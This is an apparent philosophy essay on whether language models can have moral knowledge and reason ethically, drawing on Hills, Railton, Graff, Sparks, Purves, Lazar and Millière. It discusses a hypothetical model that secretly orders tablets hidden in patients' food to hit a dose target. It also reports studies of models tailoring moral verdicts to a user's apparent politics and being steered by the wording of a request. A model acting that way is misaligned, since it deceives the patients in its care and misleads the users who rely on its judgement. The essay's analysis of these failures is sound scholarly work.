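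The engineers' case shows that a first reaction may be far from a considered view. A repairman who does nothing can say that he merely let the four miners die. Engineers who foresee the situation must choose what the robot will do, and if they make it stand still, they have planned for four deaths instead of one. The distinction between killing and letting die may still favour standing still, but it seems a weaker defence for people who had months to think. Yet participants were, if anything, more reluctant to let the engineers choose to sacrifice one person than to let the repairman do so.

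## Whether a machine can have moral knowledge

Suppose a competent adult refuses to take her heart tablets, and a nurse who is tired of arguing with her asks a language model whether it is acceptable to hide one in the patient's porridge. The model answers that this would be wrong because the decision is the patient's to make. Most medical ethicists would agree. It is much less clear whether the model knows that hiding the tablet is wrong or only produces the words of someone who does.

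Whether a machine can have moral knowledge depends on what such knowledge requires. On one account, a true belief from a reliable source is enough. On others, someone who knows that an act is wrong must also understand why it is wrong, have some feeling for what is bad about it, or be moved not to do it. These accounts apply to people too, and on the stricter ones some people lack moral knowledge they seem to have. If there are no moral truths, neither machines nor people can have moral knowledge.

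### True belief from a reliable source

On the least demanding account, knowledge is a true belief produced by a process that is usually right about such things. Someone who reads a good thermometer knows that it is 20 degrees outside, even if she doesn't know how thermometers work. By this standard, the model knows that hiding the tablet is wrong if it believes so and its training generally produces correct moral beliefs.

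It is disputable whether the model believes anything. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that researchers can use a simple linear method to identify broad moral categories in a model's internal activity, especially in the middle layers of the network. So the moral distinctions in a model's answers correspond to something inside it. But the paper also cites studies from 2022 and 2024 in which models endorsed a principle but departed from it in concrete cases, or changed their justifications to suit who the user appeared to be. Developers have since replaced those models, but the problem is general. If a model tells the nurse that hiding the tablet is wrong and tells the patient's exasperated son that it is fine, one of the answers is false, and neither looks much like a settled belief.

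Even if the model has beliefs, its training checks them only against what people wrote and which answers scored well, never against the moral facts. A text defending hiding tablets in food would have shifted the model towards that view, just as a text opposing it shifted the model the other way.

A language model learns about morality from text, just as it learns the boiling point of water. It gets the boiling point right without measuring anything itself because the people who wrote about it had measured it. If human moral opinion depends on moral truth in a similar way, the model can inherit that connection, as a student does from a textbook. If it does not, human moral opinion is no more reliable than the model's.

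Training a model on human approval also affects which errors it keeps. Suppose 101 people judge a case independently. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. Post-training similarly favours the answers that most raters like, though it is not literally a vote. It should therefore remove mistakes that raters make separately, through haste or misreading, but keep the mistakes that most of them share.

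Approval is probably a good guide to hiding tablets, but it may be a poor guide to the treatment of animals. *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks's essay for a competition on automating philosophy, gives that treatment as a case where people collectively prefer something horrific. A model trained on the approval of slave-owners would presumably have approved of slavery. It might do better than its raters if it were more consistent than they are in applying principles they accept, such as that suffering matters whoever feels it. But raters who share a prejudice are likely to mark down answers that go against it.

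### Learning ethics as children do

There is some reason to think that human moral opinion is more than convention. Railton (2020) argues in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that children become sensitive to ethical matters much as they learn a language, by predicting what will happen next and adjusting when they are wrong. To predict the people around her, an infant must form some idea of what they want and believe, which also helps her notice who is in trouble and who deserves trust. By three or four, children object to some rules from adults in authority, saying that the rules are harmful or unfair, so children are not simply absorbing adult opinion.

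Railton finds signs of this learning in the way his students judge cases where a runaway trolley will kill five people. About 80% say that one should pull a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. About 75% say that one should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. A popular explanation is that people recoil from using physical force. Railton therefore added two cases in which nobody touches anyone:

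- In *Beckon*, you beckon to a large man, who steps in front of the trolley and stops it. Between 60% and 70% of students say that one should not do this.
- In *Wave*, you wave the five people off the track, but someone standing beside it sees the same gesture and steps into the trolley's path. Between 70% and 90% say that one should do this.

Railton also asked students how far they would trust a roommate who had acted in each way. Most said they would trust the roommate less after *Beckon* or the footbridge, but about the same after *Wave* or the switch. Railton hypothesizes that students draw on a learned model of people and ask, in effect, what sort of person would do such a thing. This could explain why they are confident in their verdicts even though they cannot find a principle that fits every case. He admits that informal classroom polls are only suggestive.

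If Railton is right about how children learn ethics, machines might learn it in a similar way. Language models already learn by prediction from an enormous record of people trusting, blaming and forgiving each other. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems*, he says that people have no single value system to hand over, so the project could be to help machines learn "the most justified value system".

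But good learning does not guarantee correct moral beliefs. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues against Railton that even if sophisticated learning produces our intuitions, philosophers need to give reasons for trusting them. The difficulty seems to be a lack of feedback. An infant who expects a smile and gets a frown can correct her expectation, but someone who wrongly believes that eating meat is permissible gets no such correction unless other people disapprove. Railton's students may therefore be right about which roommate would betray them and still be wrong about whether to push the man.

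A language model also depends entirely on what other people have written, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can base moral beliefs on other people's word. Erich Matthew Jones argues that we should take seriously the view that testimony is the only foundational source of justification for moral belief. If that view is right, a model's reliance on text puts it at no special disadvantage. Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, explore an opposing view, on which other people's moral claims can give us reason to revise a judgement but never to form one. On that view, a nurse should reconsider her judgement if all her colleagues disagree with her, but she must already have formed one herself. A system that had only other people's verdicts would have no judgement of its own to revise.

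### Understanding why

The view that Lee and colleagues explore reflects a common suspicion of people who take moral claims on trust. In an example that Sliwa discusses, Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but realises that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them further, she takes a friend's word that it is wrong. Nobody would mind if she took her friend's word that it was raining. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills explains the difference by arguing that Eleanor may have moral knowledge but lacks moral understanding.

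Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, sets out what understanding requires. In the tablet case, the nurse must judge that hiding the tablet is wrong and that it is wrong because it takes the decision away from the patient. Both judgements must be true. She must also be able, in suitable circumstances, to do six things:

- follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong
- explain why it is wrong in her own words
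- conclude that it is wrong from the fact that it takes the decision away from the patient
- draw the right conclusion about a similar case from the reason that applies there
- give the right reason when she knows only that it is wrong
- give the right reason in a similar case when she knows only the verdict

Hills compares these abilities to knowing how to swim. Eleanor's friend can tell her that eating meat is wrong, and even why, but Eleanor has to practise before she can judge a new case.

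Language models appear to have all six abilities in a wide range of familiar cases, though how reliably they identify what matters is an empirical question. Suppose the patient wants her tablet but hates the taste, and has asked the nurse to hide it in her porridge. Someone who had only memorised that hiding tablets is wrong would still object. A model that answers that this is acceptable, because the patient made the decision herself, is doing more than repeating a verdict.

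Learning everything from text does not by itself put a model in Eleanor's position. Eleanor's belief is deferential because it still rests on her friend's word, and if the friend changed her mind, Eleanor would have no grounds for disagreeing. A nurse who learned all her medical ethics from books is not deferring to them if she can now work out what to do about the porridge. Text also contains arguments, replies and changes of mind, not just verdicts, and Hills regards talking a problem through as an exercise of understanding.

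The corresponding question about a model is what its verdict rests on now. If its verdict on the porridge changed with the user's apparent politics, the model would be deferring to whoever happened to be using it. It would be in a worse position than Eleanor, who at least chose a friend she had reason to trust. A model could easily understand some moral matters and defer on others, much as people do.

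Deferring to others is sometimes right. Hills cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but often fails to recognise it, even when women explain why something is sexist. Peter should believe them anyway. Likewise, a care robot that reads faces poorly should believe a nurse who says that a patient is too frightened to decide. The robot could then know that it ought to wait without understanding why.

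Some philosophers deny that understanding is so hard to pass on. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that a suitably cooperative exchange can give the listener understanding as well as knowledge. This fits ordinary teaching, in which a student asks questions and the teacher adjusts the explanation. It fits the way a model is used better than the way it is trained, because a user can argue with a model for an hour, but the people who wrote its training text were writing for other readers and never learned what the model had got wrong.

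Another criticism, which Hills attributes to Howell, is that a belief taken on trust may be cut off from the believer's feelings, motives and other beliefs. The gap between models' stated principles and their verdicts on particular cases looks like an example of this. Hills replies that beliefs not taken on trust can be isolated too. Someone may "just see" that stem cell research is acceptable without connecting this to her other beliefs. Isolation is therefore evidence that a model understands less than its explanations suggest, but not that it acquired its beliefs in the wrong way.

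Recent writers disagree about whether to ask what underlies a model's performance. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, considers the older criteria for artificial moral agents obsolete for language models because they assumed that people could see how the machine worked. He proposes ten functional criteria instead, including sensitivity to context. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, insist that a system's performance and its underlying capacities are separate questions. Brophy's approach suits a hospital deciding whether to use a model, but it does not establish whether the model understands anything, unless understanding is the same as performing well.

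Hills's account comes closer to this than one might expect, because it treats grasping a reason as having certain abilities. A critic could accept the account and look for unfamiliar cases in which a model's abilities fail, or argue that the abilities are not enough. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* makes the second argument, objecting that Hills's list of abilities cannot account for the importance of first-personal experience. A doctor might explain well why colleagues should not talk about patients as if they weren't there, and still feel, after a week in a hospital bed, that she had never understood it before.

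### Feeling pain and recognising it

Sentimentalists like David Hume think moral judgement depends on feelings such as sympathy and indignation. If a machine feels nothing, perhaps it cannot know what is wrong with hurting someone.

Someone born unable to feel physical pain can surely still know that burning people is wrong. But she meets Véliz's condition because she has felt something, such as fear or loneliness, whereas a machine may never have felt anything.

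A machine that has never felt anything could still know a great deal about pain, because people say that pain is bad, go to great lengths to stop it, and have written about whether a kidney stone or a broken rib was worse after having both. But the machine lacks acquaintance with the feeling itself, which is a large part of what makes pain bad. It can correctly say that a nurse should not change a burn dressing without pain relief because it would hurt, but it knows this reason only by description. This is a good argument that the machine does not fully understand why the act is wrong, but a much weaker argument that it does not know the act is wrong.

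Railton thinks that a machine could respond well to suffering without feeling any, provided that it simulated the person's inner state accurately and gave the person's goals weight for their own sake. He compares this to translation, where a system might render a French line as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" without feeling nostalgia. The comparison is convincing about conduct, since a translation is good if the English is right, whatever the translator felt, but it is less convincing about understanding. Someone who has never missed anything seems not to understand part of what the line is about.

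Some sentimentalists could even accept that machines can have moral knowledge. Suppose that what makes an act wrong is that informed and impartial people would disapprove of it. A machine could then know that an act is wrong by predicting their reaction. Similarly, a colour-blind man can use an instrument to find out that a tomato is red, even though redness depends on how things look to people with normal sight. Sentimentalism rules out moral knowledge in an unfeeling machine only if judging an act to be wrong consists in feeling disapproval.

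Even a machine that knew a lot about suffering might fail to notice it. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Joris Graff (2024) argues that moral competence requires skill in recognising which features of a situation matter morally, and how. He draws on Aristotelian philosophers who compare this skill to perception. For example, a good nurse sees that a patient is embarrassed, and sees this as a reason to close the curtain. Graff doubts that programmers could write this skill down as rules, so a machine would have to learn it from examples.

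Graff's objection to learning from examples comes from Wittgenstein. Any finite set of examples fits indefinitely many rules. People still tend to draw the same lesson from examples because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, which includes similar bodies, upbringings and perceptions of what resembles what, but a neural network does not share it. Graff imagines a care robot that learns to intervene when a forgetful patient, who must avoid gluten for his health, tries to order bread. When gluten-free bread comes on the market, the robot stops him from buying that too, because it learned to respond to things that look like bread rather than to the harm that gluten does.

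A language model would be unlikely to make this mistake, since it was trained on many explanations of why people avoid gluten. Graff also says that when a network goes wrong, nobody can ask it to imagine the situation from another person's point of view. Anyone can now ask a language model to do that, and its answer will often improve.

His main conclusion survives these changes, partly because it is modest. Graff accepts that a trained machine might do the right thing as often as a good person does, but he denies that we could reliably predict this in advance. When we correct a friend, we can usually tell from her tone of voice and her reasons whether she has understood. Graff, like Sparrow on remorse, thinks such signs depend on a shared life. Language models may make the difficulty worse, because post-training tends to reward answers that sound as if the model has understood. A model may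 therefore accept a correction gracefully whether or not the correction will affect how it handles the next case.

This limits what we can know about the machine without limiting its knowledge of right and wrong. It can also be partly tested, because engineers can correct a model on one case and check whether the correction carries over to cases that look quite different. Graff himself thinks machines may be suitable for some limited areas, such as disaster triage, where many countries already use formal procedures to keep decisions impersonal.

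Railton and Graff agree that people learn moral competence as a skill, not as a list of principles, but they disagree about what this learning requires. Railton mentions curiosity, a default willingness to trust and cooperate, and a large capacity for learning, while Graff adds human biology and upbringing. Training on text may not provide even what Railton requires, because the children he describes learn by helping, sharing and arguing with people who respond to them. A model in its first stage of training only processes descriptions of these activities.

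### Being moved

If a nurse says that hiding tablets is wrong but cheerfully hides one whenever it is convenient, her colleagues may doubt that she believes what she says. Many philosophers think that judging an act to be wrong involves being moved, at least slightly, not to do it. If they are right, knowing that an act is wrong also requires this motivation.

Sparks explains why this is puzzling. A belief is meant to match the world, whereas a desire is meant to change it. Two hospital documents differ in the same way. If what a patient took does not match the record of doses given, the record is wrong, but if it does not match the prescription, the mistake is in the treatment. A moral judgement seems to resemble both documents, because a nurse who makes one tries to get it right and also acts on it. According to the widely accepted Humean theory of motivation, no single mental state can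 serve both purposes.

For Sparks, a moral judgement also lets people stand back from what they want and ask whether it would be right. He looks for this ability in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward. The reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, motivates the system in a sense, since it determines what the system learns to do. But a system whose only goal is to maximise a given reward cannot ask whether it ought to maximise it.

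Sparks finds more promise in a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. But a machine that became certain of people's preferences would have no reason to ask anything more, even if those preferences were terrible. Sparks thinks it should still be able to ask whether satisfying them is right. He concludes that the machine needs some lasting uncertainty about its goal, and admits that nobody knows what kind of uncertainty this would be or how to build it.

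This account does not quite fit a language model, which does not normally use reward scores after training. If anything motivates the model, it is the dispositions it acquired in training. So a reasonable test is whether judging an act to be wrong makes the model less likely to perform it, even when its instructions favour the act.

Suppose a hospital gives a model control of the kitchen orders and instructs it to ensure that patients take 95% of their doses. Whenever someone asks, the model outputs that hiding tablets is wrong, but it orders tablets crushed into the porridge whenever the figure falls to 94%. In that case, its verdict doesn't affect what it does. If it instead leaves the porridge alone and the figure stays at 94%, the verdict may be influencing its actions in some of the ways that a conviction influences a nurse's.

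A simple filter that blocked orders for crushed tablets would also pass this test. But someone who opposes deceiving patients has reason to do more than avoid one kind of order. She might warn a patient that a colleague has hidden a tablet in his soup, or point out that a ward where many competent patients refuse treatment should not be aiming for 95%. A model that did this because of what it judged wrong would be questioning its own goal, which is close to what Sparks is looking for. The model's own explanation would not settle whether its judgement really produced the behaviour.

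The requirement itself may be too strict. A severely depressed nurse may know that she ought to check on a patient and feel no inclination to get up. Hills likewise allows that someone might see that an act is right without caring very much. The usual reply is that moral judgements move people unless something interferes, as depression does. That reply would not apply to a machine that had never been moved by any of its verdicts. But the machine might still have true and well-founded beliefs about what is wrong, and it seems odd to deny that these are knowledge just because they don't move it.

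### What a model means by "wrong"

A visitor to another country may report that it is wrong there to eat with the left hand, and mean only that the local people disapprove. The philosopher R. M. Hare called this an inverted-commas use of a moral word. Perhaps a language model can use "wrong" only in this way. It learned the word from people's usage, and its developers then rewarded it for answers that people liked, so its "wrong" might refer to whatever people call wrong.

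This inference is too quick. A child also learns the word from her parents, who reward her for using it as they do, but she does not mean "my parents disapprove" by it, and she can eventually say that her parents are wrong. According to Sparks, part of making a moral judgement is being able to ask whether an act really is right, whatever explanation someone gives of why it is. So anyone who treats "right" as a synonym for "maximises utility" has missed its meaning. Language models have also learned this feature of our usage. They can treat it as an open question whether something that everyone approves of is wrong, and few would say that slavery was right while most people accepted it.

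Words can also refer to things the speaker cannot identify. Hilary Putnam observed that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell them apart. If a model belongs to our linguistic community in the relevant sense, its word "wrong" refers to whatever ours does, even if the model often misapplies it.

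Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that language models take part in the practice of making claims. He argues that a speaker must be answerable for what she says. Others can challenge her, and she may have to withdraw the claim or lose her standing to make similar ones. People who use a language model hold one another answerable in this way, but the model undertakes no commitments. He concludes that meaning and correctness depend on the people, and that no improvement in the model's behaviour could change this, because the requirement concerns its position in the practice and not its abilities. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

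Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, raises a related doubt on ethical grounds. Almotahari argues that cooperative speakers respect their listeners by caring about getting things right for them, that we owe respect to those who respect us, and that we do not owe language models this respect. So they are not cooperative speakers, and Almotahari further argues that they cannot make assertions and may not know what their words mean. People who think that a model might have moral standing will not grant the premise that we owe it no such respect. The conclusion about meaning is also open to question, because a con man has no respect for his victims but knows what "wrong" means. Almotahari could reply that the con man is capable of cooperative speech and chooses not to engage in it.

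If either of them is correct, the model, like a printed leaflet, knows nothing about the matter, but the nurse can still learn something from its answer. When she reads that hiding the tablet is wrong, she takes "wrong" in its ordinary sense, and the sentence is true in that sense.

Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment by the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, suggests a different test. In it, a distant society's use of "wrong" tracks bad consequences, while ours tracks breaches of duty. The two societies seem to disagree about what is wrong, whereas they would be talking about different things if a word simply referred to whatever guided its use. This is apparently because both use the word to decide what to do and what to blame people for. By this test, a model's word "wrong" could mean the same as ours even if its moral views were bizarre, provided that its judgements guided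 its conduct. If they did not, it would be harder to say that the word meant more than "what people call wrong".

### What different metaethical views imply

Naturalism is the view most favorable to machine moral knowledge, because it treats moral facts as part of the natural world. Railton, a naturalist, holds roughly that an act is right if it would be rational to approve of it with full information and equal concern for everyone it affects. He also thinks that rightness helps to explain events, for example because unfair arrangements tend to cause unrest. If so, representing rightness would help a system trained to predict events. But Sinclair (2006), in *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics*, argues that rightness as Railton defines it cannot play this explanatory role in a good empirical theory. A machine might then predict unrest from people's anger and poverty without needing to identify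 what was unfair.

The other views make different demands. The table sets out simple versions of each.

| View | What a moral judgement is | Whether a machine could have moral knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalism | A belief about natural facts, such as what serves everyone's interests | Yes, if it can learn those facts from evidence, as it learns others |
| Intuitionism | A belief in a moral truth, which rests in the end on truths that people can see directly | Only second-hand, through the intuitions people have written down, unless it can see such truths itself |
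| Sentimentalism | A belief about what would arouse approval or disapproval in suitable people | Yes, if it can predict their feelings, even if it has none |
| Expressivism | An expression of an attitude, such as disapproval, that normally guides action | Only if it has such attitudes, whether or not they involve feeling |
| Constructivism | A conclusion about which principles rational agents would accept under suitable conditions | Yes, if it can work the principles out, though they may bind it only if it is such an agent itself |

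## What separates reasoning ethically from complying with rules

Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child who would not notice if he asked for more. He may do this because it is right, or because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant says a shopkeeper with the first motive acts from duty, while one with the second merely acts in accordance with duty. A customer who saw only the prices could not tell which motive he had.

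A care robot that leaves a patient alone after she refuses her medication acts in accordance with duty. The Andersons want it to also act from duty, which they take to mean consulting a principle it can cite.

Citing a principle is little evidence of ethical reasoning, since a cash machine could print "honesty is a duty" on every receipt. Consulting the principle before acting is not much stronger evidence. Suppose a shopkeeper's apprentice looks up every price in a manual that tells him to charge everybody the same. He consults a principle, follows it and can cite it, but he would do the same if the owner swapped the manual for one that recommended overcharging children.

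MedEthEx, the Andersons' medical advice program, is in the apprentice's position. If someone reversed the sign of its autonomy scores, it would advise doctors to keep pressing patients whose refusals of treatment were fully autonomous, and it would cite the altered principle as justification. Someone could corrupt a nurse too, but she might notice that the new instructions were making her patients miserable. She partly understands what the old principle was for, so she has a basis for objecting to the new one.

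### Whether rules can capture moral judgement

Perhaps no set of rules could capture everything that ethical reasoning requires. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Jonathan Dancy holds that a fact can count in favour of an act in one case and against a similar act in another. A patient's enjoyment of a visit is usually a reason to allow it, but if a visitor enjoys frightening her, his enjoyment is a reason to keep him out. If any consideration can reverse in this way, a fixed list of duties will sometimes give the wrong answer.

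Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, use this idea against autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a person directing them. Their argument applies to other machines as well:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that a finite set of rules can capture it and that applying the rules takes no further moral judgement.
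2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, no machine can exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues point out that philosophers who believe in general principles often deny that morality can be codified, too. John Stuart Mill thought that every rule of conduct would need exceptions, and Ross told people with conflicting duties to study the situation until they formed a considered opinion. Purves and colleagues take no position on what moral judgement needs instead of rules. It might be practical wisdom, consciousness, or the ability to adjust principles and verdicts until they fit together, but they doubt that a computer could have any of these.

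They accept that a machine might make fewer mistakes than a person. In a hospital, a robot might be better than a nurse at avoiding factual mistakes, such as misreading a label, and practical ones, such as spilling the medicine. But they think a machine without moral judgement will always be liable to make moral mistakes, such as giving a patient's refusal too little weight.

The claim that morality cannot be codified is plausible but hard to prove. MedEthEx's one-sentence principle covers every case of the dilemma it addresses, so a small part of medical ethics seems codifiable once somebody has supplied the scores. A defender of codes can also answer each counterexample by adding an exception. McDowell predicts that another counterexample will always follow, but no number of examples could prove this prediction.

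A more serious problem with the claim that machines need codifiable morality is that it may not apply to language models. The claim is reasonable for a machine whose programmers write its moral rules, because they can include only what they can state. But nobody wrote a language model a rule about frightening visitors. It learned from examples, and it may respond to differences that nobody has put into words. Railton and Graff both think people acquire much of their moral skill this way.

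The argument that machines cannot be ethical because morality is not codifiable relies on two senses of "codifiable". In the broad sense, any procedure a computer can run is codified. This includes a trained network, which is a finite set of numerical values that a computer combines by arithmetic, without any moral judgement. Machines need morality to be codifiable only in this sense. McDowell and Dancy give us reason to doubt only that people could write morality down as rules to follow, in terms such as "refusal" and "harm". McDowell's cases give no reason to think that arithmetic could never produce the right verdicts.

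Purves and colleagues also cite Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who doubted that formal rules could reproduce people's tacit, intuitive knowledge. Language models have made this doubt harder to sustain. Few people could state rules for when a condolence letter sounds cold, but a language model, which runs on formal procedures, can usually identify one that does. This shows that a computer can reproduce tacit knowledge, but not that the model has good moral judgement.

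### Acting for the right reasons

In their second argument, Purves and colleagues object to letting a machine decide who lives and dies, even if its decisions are as good as those of any human, because it would not act for the right reasons. This argument does not depend on whether morality can be codified.

They support this with two imaginary soldiers. One hates an ethnic group and enlists because the war will let him kill its members, though he shoots only legitimate targets. The other is a sociopath who follows the laws of war perfectly and is unmoved by anyone's death. Many people would be uneasy about sending either man to fight, even though neither breaks a rule. One explanation comes from just war theory, which traditionally requires those who fight to have the right intention.

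Purves and colleagues consider two accounts of acting for a reason. On one, a belief and a desire together cause the action. A nurse dims the light because she wants her patient to sleep and believes that the light is keeping the patient awake. On the other, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends, the nurse takes the fact that the light is keeping her patient awake to count in favour of dimming it. They think a machine can do neither, because it has no beliefs, desires or attitudes of this kind.

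Whether a machine could have beliefs is disputed. Semler points out that leading theories define beliefs without mentioning feeling. On some accounts, acting for a reason also needs no conscious belief or desire. Roughly, an agent acts for a reason on these accounts if a fact that favours the act leads the agent to do it, through a process that would have responded suitably to different facts. For example, a robot might leave a patient alone because she refused a tablet, but it would have given her the tablet if she had accepted it and called the doctor if she had seemed confused.

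This account risks including too much. A thermostat turns the heating on because the room is cold, which is a good reason, but it would do the same if the house were empty. The obvious remedy is to require an agent to respond to a wide range of the facts that matter. Acting for a reason then becomes a matter of degree, and a machine could do it to some extent without being conscious.

In *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim, who has escaped from slavery, even though he sincerely believes he ought to turn Jim in and could cite no principle in favor of helping him. Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck still acts for the right reason, because he responds to Jim as a fellow human being. If she is right, a person can act well without believing that the act is right. But Huck is fond of Jim, so someone who thinks that acting for the right reasons requires caring can accept the example and still exclude machines.

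Researchers have tried to build a machine whose conduct depends on reasons. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) starts with an agent that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and adds a filter that removes morally impermissible options. In a hospital, the filter might work like this:

1. The robot's picture of the situation includes labels for morally relevant facts, such as "the patient has refused" and "the patient is confused".
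2. Default rules link each fact to a kind of action. A refusal favours leaving the patient alone, and confusion favours calling the doctor.
3. A ranking determines which rule prevails if they conflict. Here, the rule about confusion outranks the rule about refusal.
4. The filter, which uses the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons, works out which actions remain permissible, and the robot chooses the most rewarding of these.

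If the patient has refused and is also confused, the robot must call the doctor. *Acting for the Right Reasons* also aims for an agent that gradually learns its default rules from a moral judge's feedback. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) pursues the same idea, with agents that recognise reasons, infer obligations from them and must then fulfil those obligations.

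The refusal affects what such a robot does, as a reason that a stronger reason can outweigh. This improves on the apprentice's manual, which lists prices but not what makes them fair. However, the part of the robot that chooses among the permitted actions selects them only for reward. If pestering patients earned more reward and the filter failed, the robot would pester them.

*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) tries to tell ethical reasoning from rule-following by behaviour, on the idea that someone who helps for moral reasons should go on helping when they have to give up more to do it. Its experiment used trained agents in a simulated world, where a tall agent could help a short one, and varied how much the helper had to give up. An agent that never changed its behaviour would also pass this test, so the researchers would need to compare helping with some morally neutral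 activity. They had not yet done this, and they drew no conclusions about their agents' moral reasoning. Even with that comparison, it would matter what the agent had to give up. A nurse should answer a patient's bell when she is tired, but not when it would mean leaving someone who is bleeding.

Purves and colleagues think that if machines cannot act for the right reasons, there is a strong objection to letting them make life-and-death decisions, but that sufficiently good results could outweigh it. They even accept that the objection applies to a landmine that can tell soldiers from children but not to an ordinary landmine, because only the improved one chooses whom to kill. The objection would also apply to the care robot, at least when missing a dose could be fatal.

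Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects the argument as unsound. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) objects that the argument compares machines with ideal soldiers. Real soldiers will probably act for the right reasons but may not, whereas a machine without reasons cannot act for the wrong ones. This seems a good reply to the case of the soldier who hates his targets, because his bad reason disturbs us, not his lack of a good one. The sociopath is a closer match for the machine. People may distrust him partly because they doubt that he would keep obeying the rules if nobody were watching, and a reliable machine would not raise that worry.

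We would probably still feel some unease about the sociopath even if we were certain how he would behave, because he seems not to grasp what he is taking from people. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins later made a similar objection in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, claiming that artificial agents cannot understand the value of human life. The dispute is then again about what understanding requires.

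### Why rules run out

The robot with the filter also has to determine whether the patient has refused. Suppose its rule is to leave patients alone when they refuse, and she turns her head away as it approaches. The designers could add a second rule, that turning away counts as refusing if the patient has seen the tablet. But perhaps she glanced at the tablet without her glasses on. A third rule could define "seen", but somebody would still have to apply the words of that definition to her case.

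If applying a rule always required another rule, nobody could ever apply one, so at some point an agent must apply a rule without consulting another. Kant made this point, and called judgement a talent that people can practise but that no set of rules can supply. He remarked that a doctor may know many excellent rules and still fail to see which one applies to a case.

This regress applies equally to nurses, so it does not show that machines cannot judge. A nurse stops it by seeing that the patient turned away to cough. A programmed robot might stop it with a sensor that registers a refusal whenever a patient's head turns more than 40 degrees. MedEthEx stops it with input from a human user, and a language model does so with whatever it has learned about how people refuse things.

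The problem with the sensor is that it responds to an angle, which is only loosely connected with what the patient wants. Its working mechanically is no objection, since the nurse's brain may ultimately work that way too. The regress shows that complying with a rule already takes judgement, or some substitute for it. The designers of a rule-following robot have either supplied that judgement themselves or left it to someone else.

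### Responding to reasons and defeating rules

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, and moral competence as the part that concerns moral reasons. He divides competence into an analytical part, knowing which reasons support which actions, and a practical part, being disposed to act accordingly. Someone may have either without the other. Huckleberry Finn, for example, has a good deal of practical competence but little analytical competence. Lazar adds that people who want to behave better don't usually consider a doctorate in moral philosophy the most direct way to do so.

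Lazar argues that rules cannot replace this competence in a machine that does many kinds of work, because nobody could write rules for every combination of circumstances it will meet. Any set of instructions will be incomplete and ambiguous, so something has to interpret it. He makes the same point about safeguards outside the machine. A separate program that checks a robot's actions for harm has to recognise harm, so adding it moves the problem of judgement to that program.

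For Lazar, competence includes recognising when a rule is defeated or has no authority. Suppose a ward admits no visitors after eight o'clock, and the daughter of a dying patient arrives at half past. The rule is good, but a competent nurse sees that it should give way. If the ward's manager told the nurse to stop recording refusals because they made the figures look bad, she should see that he had no right to.

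Competent people also follow rules that go against their own judgement. A nurse may be certain that she has measured a dose correctly and still have a colleague check it, as the hospital requires. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued that a rule can give someone a reason not to act on her own assessment. The nurse knows that people who feel certain are sometimes wrong, and that the check works only if nurses do it even when they feel sure. On an ordinary day, she may behave exactly like a nurse who complies out of habit. They would differ if a patient's heart stopped and no one else was in the room, because only the nurse who knew what the check was for would see that she should give the dose without it.

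### When norms conflict

*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) argues that language models comply with norms without being able to reason about them. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. These norms usually agree, but some requests bring them into conflict. Millière claims that a model then tends to follow whichever norm the wording of the request makes most prominent, even if another norm matters more. He calls this alignment shallow because training has strengthened separate dispositions without giving the model a way to decide between them.

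People have quick dispositions too, but Millière thinks they can stop and override them. He proposes that real deliberation over norms involves at least four things:

- reliably detecting conflicts between norms, including in unfamiliar situations
- assessing how relevant and how strong each norm is in the circumstances
- resolving the conflict in a principled way by weighing the considerations
- acting in line with the outcome

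Millière found that models that write out their reasoning before answering still fell short of this. Sometimes a serious concern appeared in the reasoning but did not stop the model from answering. His evidence comes from models available up to early 2025, so it does not show how often current models fail in this way. He considered it promising that OpenAI had begun training models to reason about its written safety policies before answering, though he did not think this had solved the problem.

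One objection is that people fall for manipulation too. Millière answers that this happens mostly when they fail to deliberate, for example because they are rushed, and that officials trained to protect secrets are very hard to manipulate. But those officials may be resisting partly by refusing to deliberate. An official who weighs every argument for making an exception may eventually be persuaded by a clever but bad one, and she reduces that risk by saying only that she is not allowed to discuss the subject.

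A better sign of ethical reasoning than resistance to manipulation is that a system changes its answer when someone gives it a good reason and keeps it when someone only repeats a request more urgently. Resistance alone is not a sign of ethical reasoning, because a crude filter that blocked every message containing the word "tablet" would also resist manipulation very well. Millière's four conditions describe this responsiveness to reasons better than a count of successful manipulations does.

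### Six marks of ethical reasoning

These arguments suggest what to look for in a system that reasons ethically:

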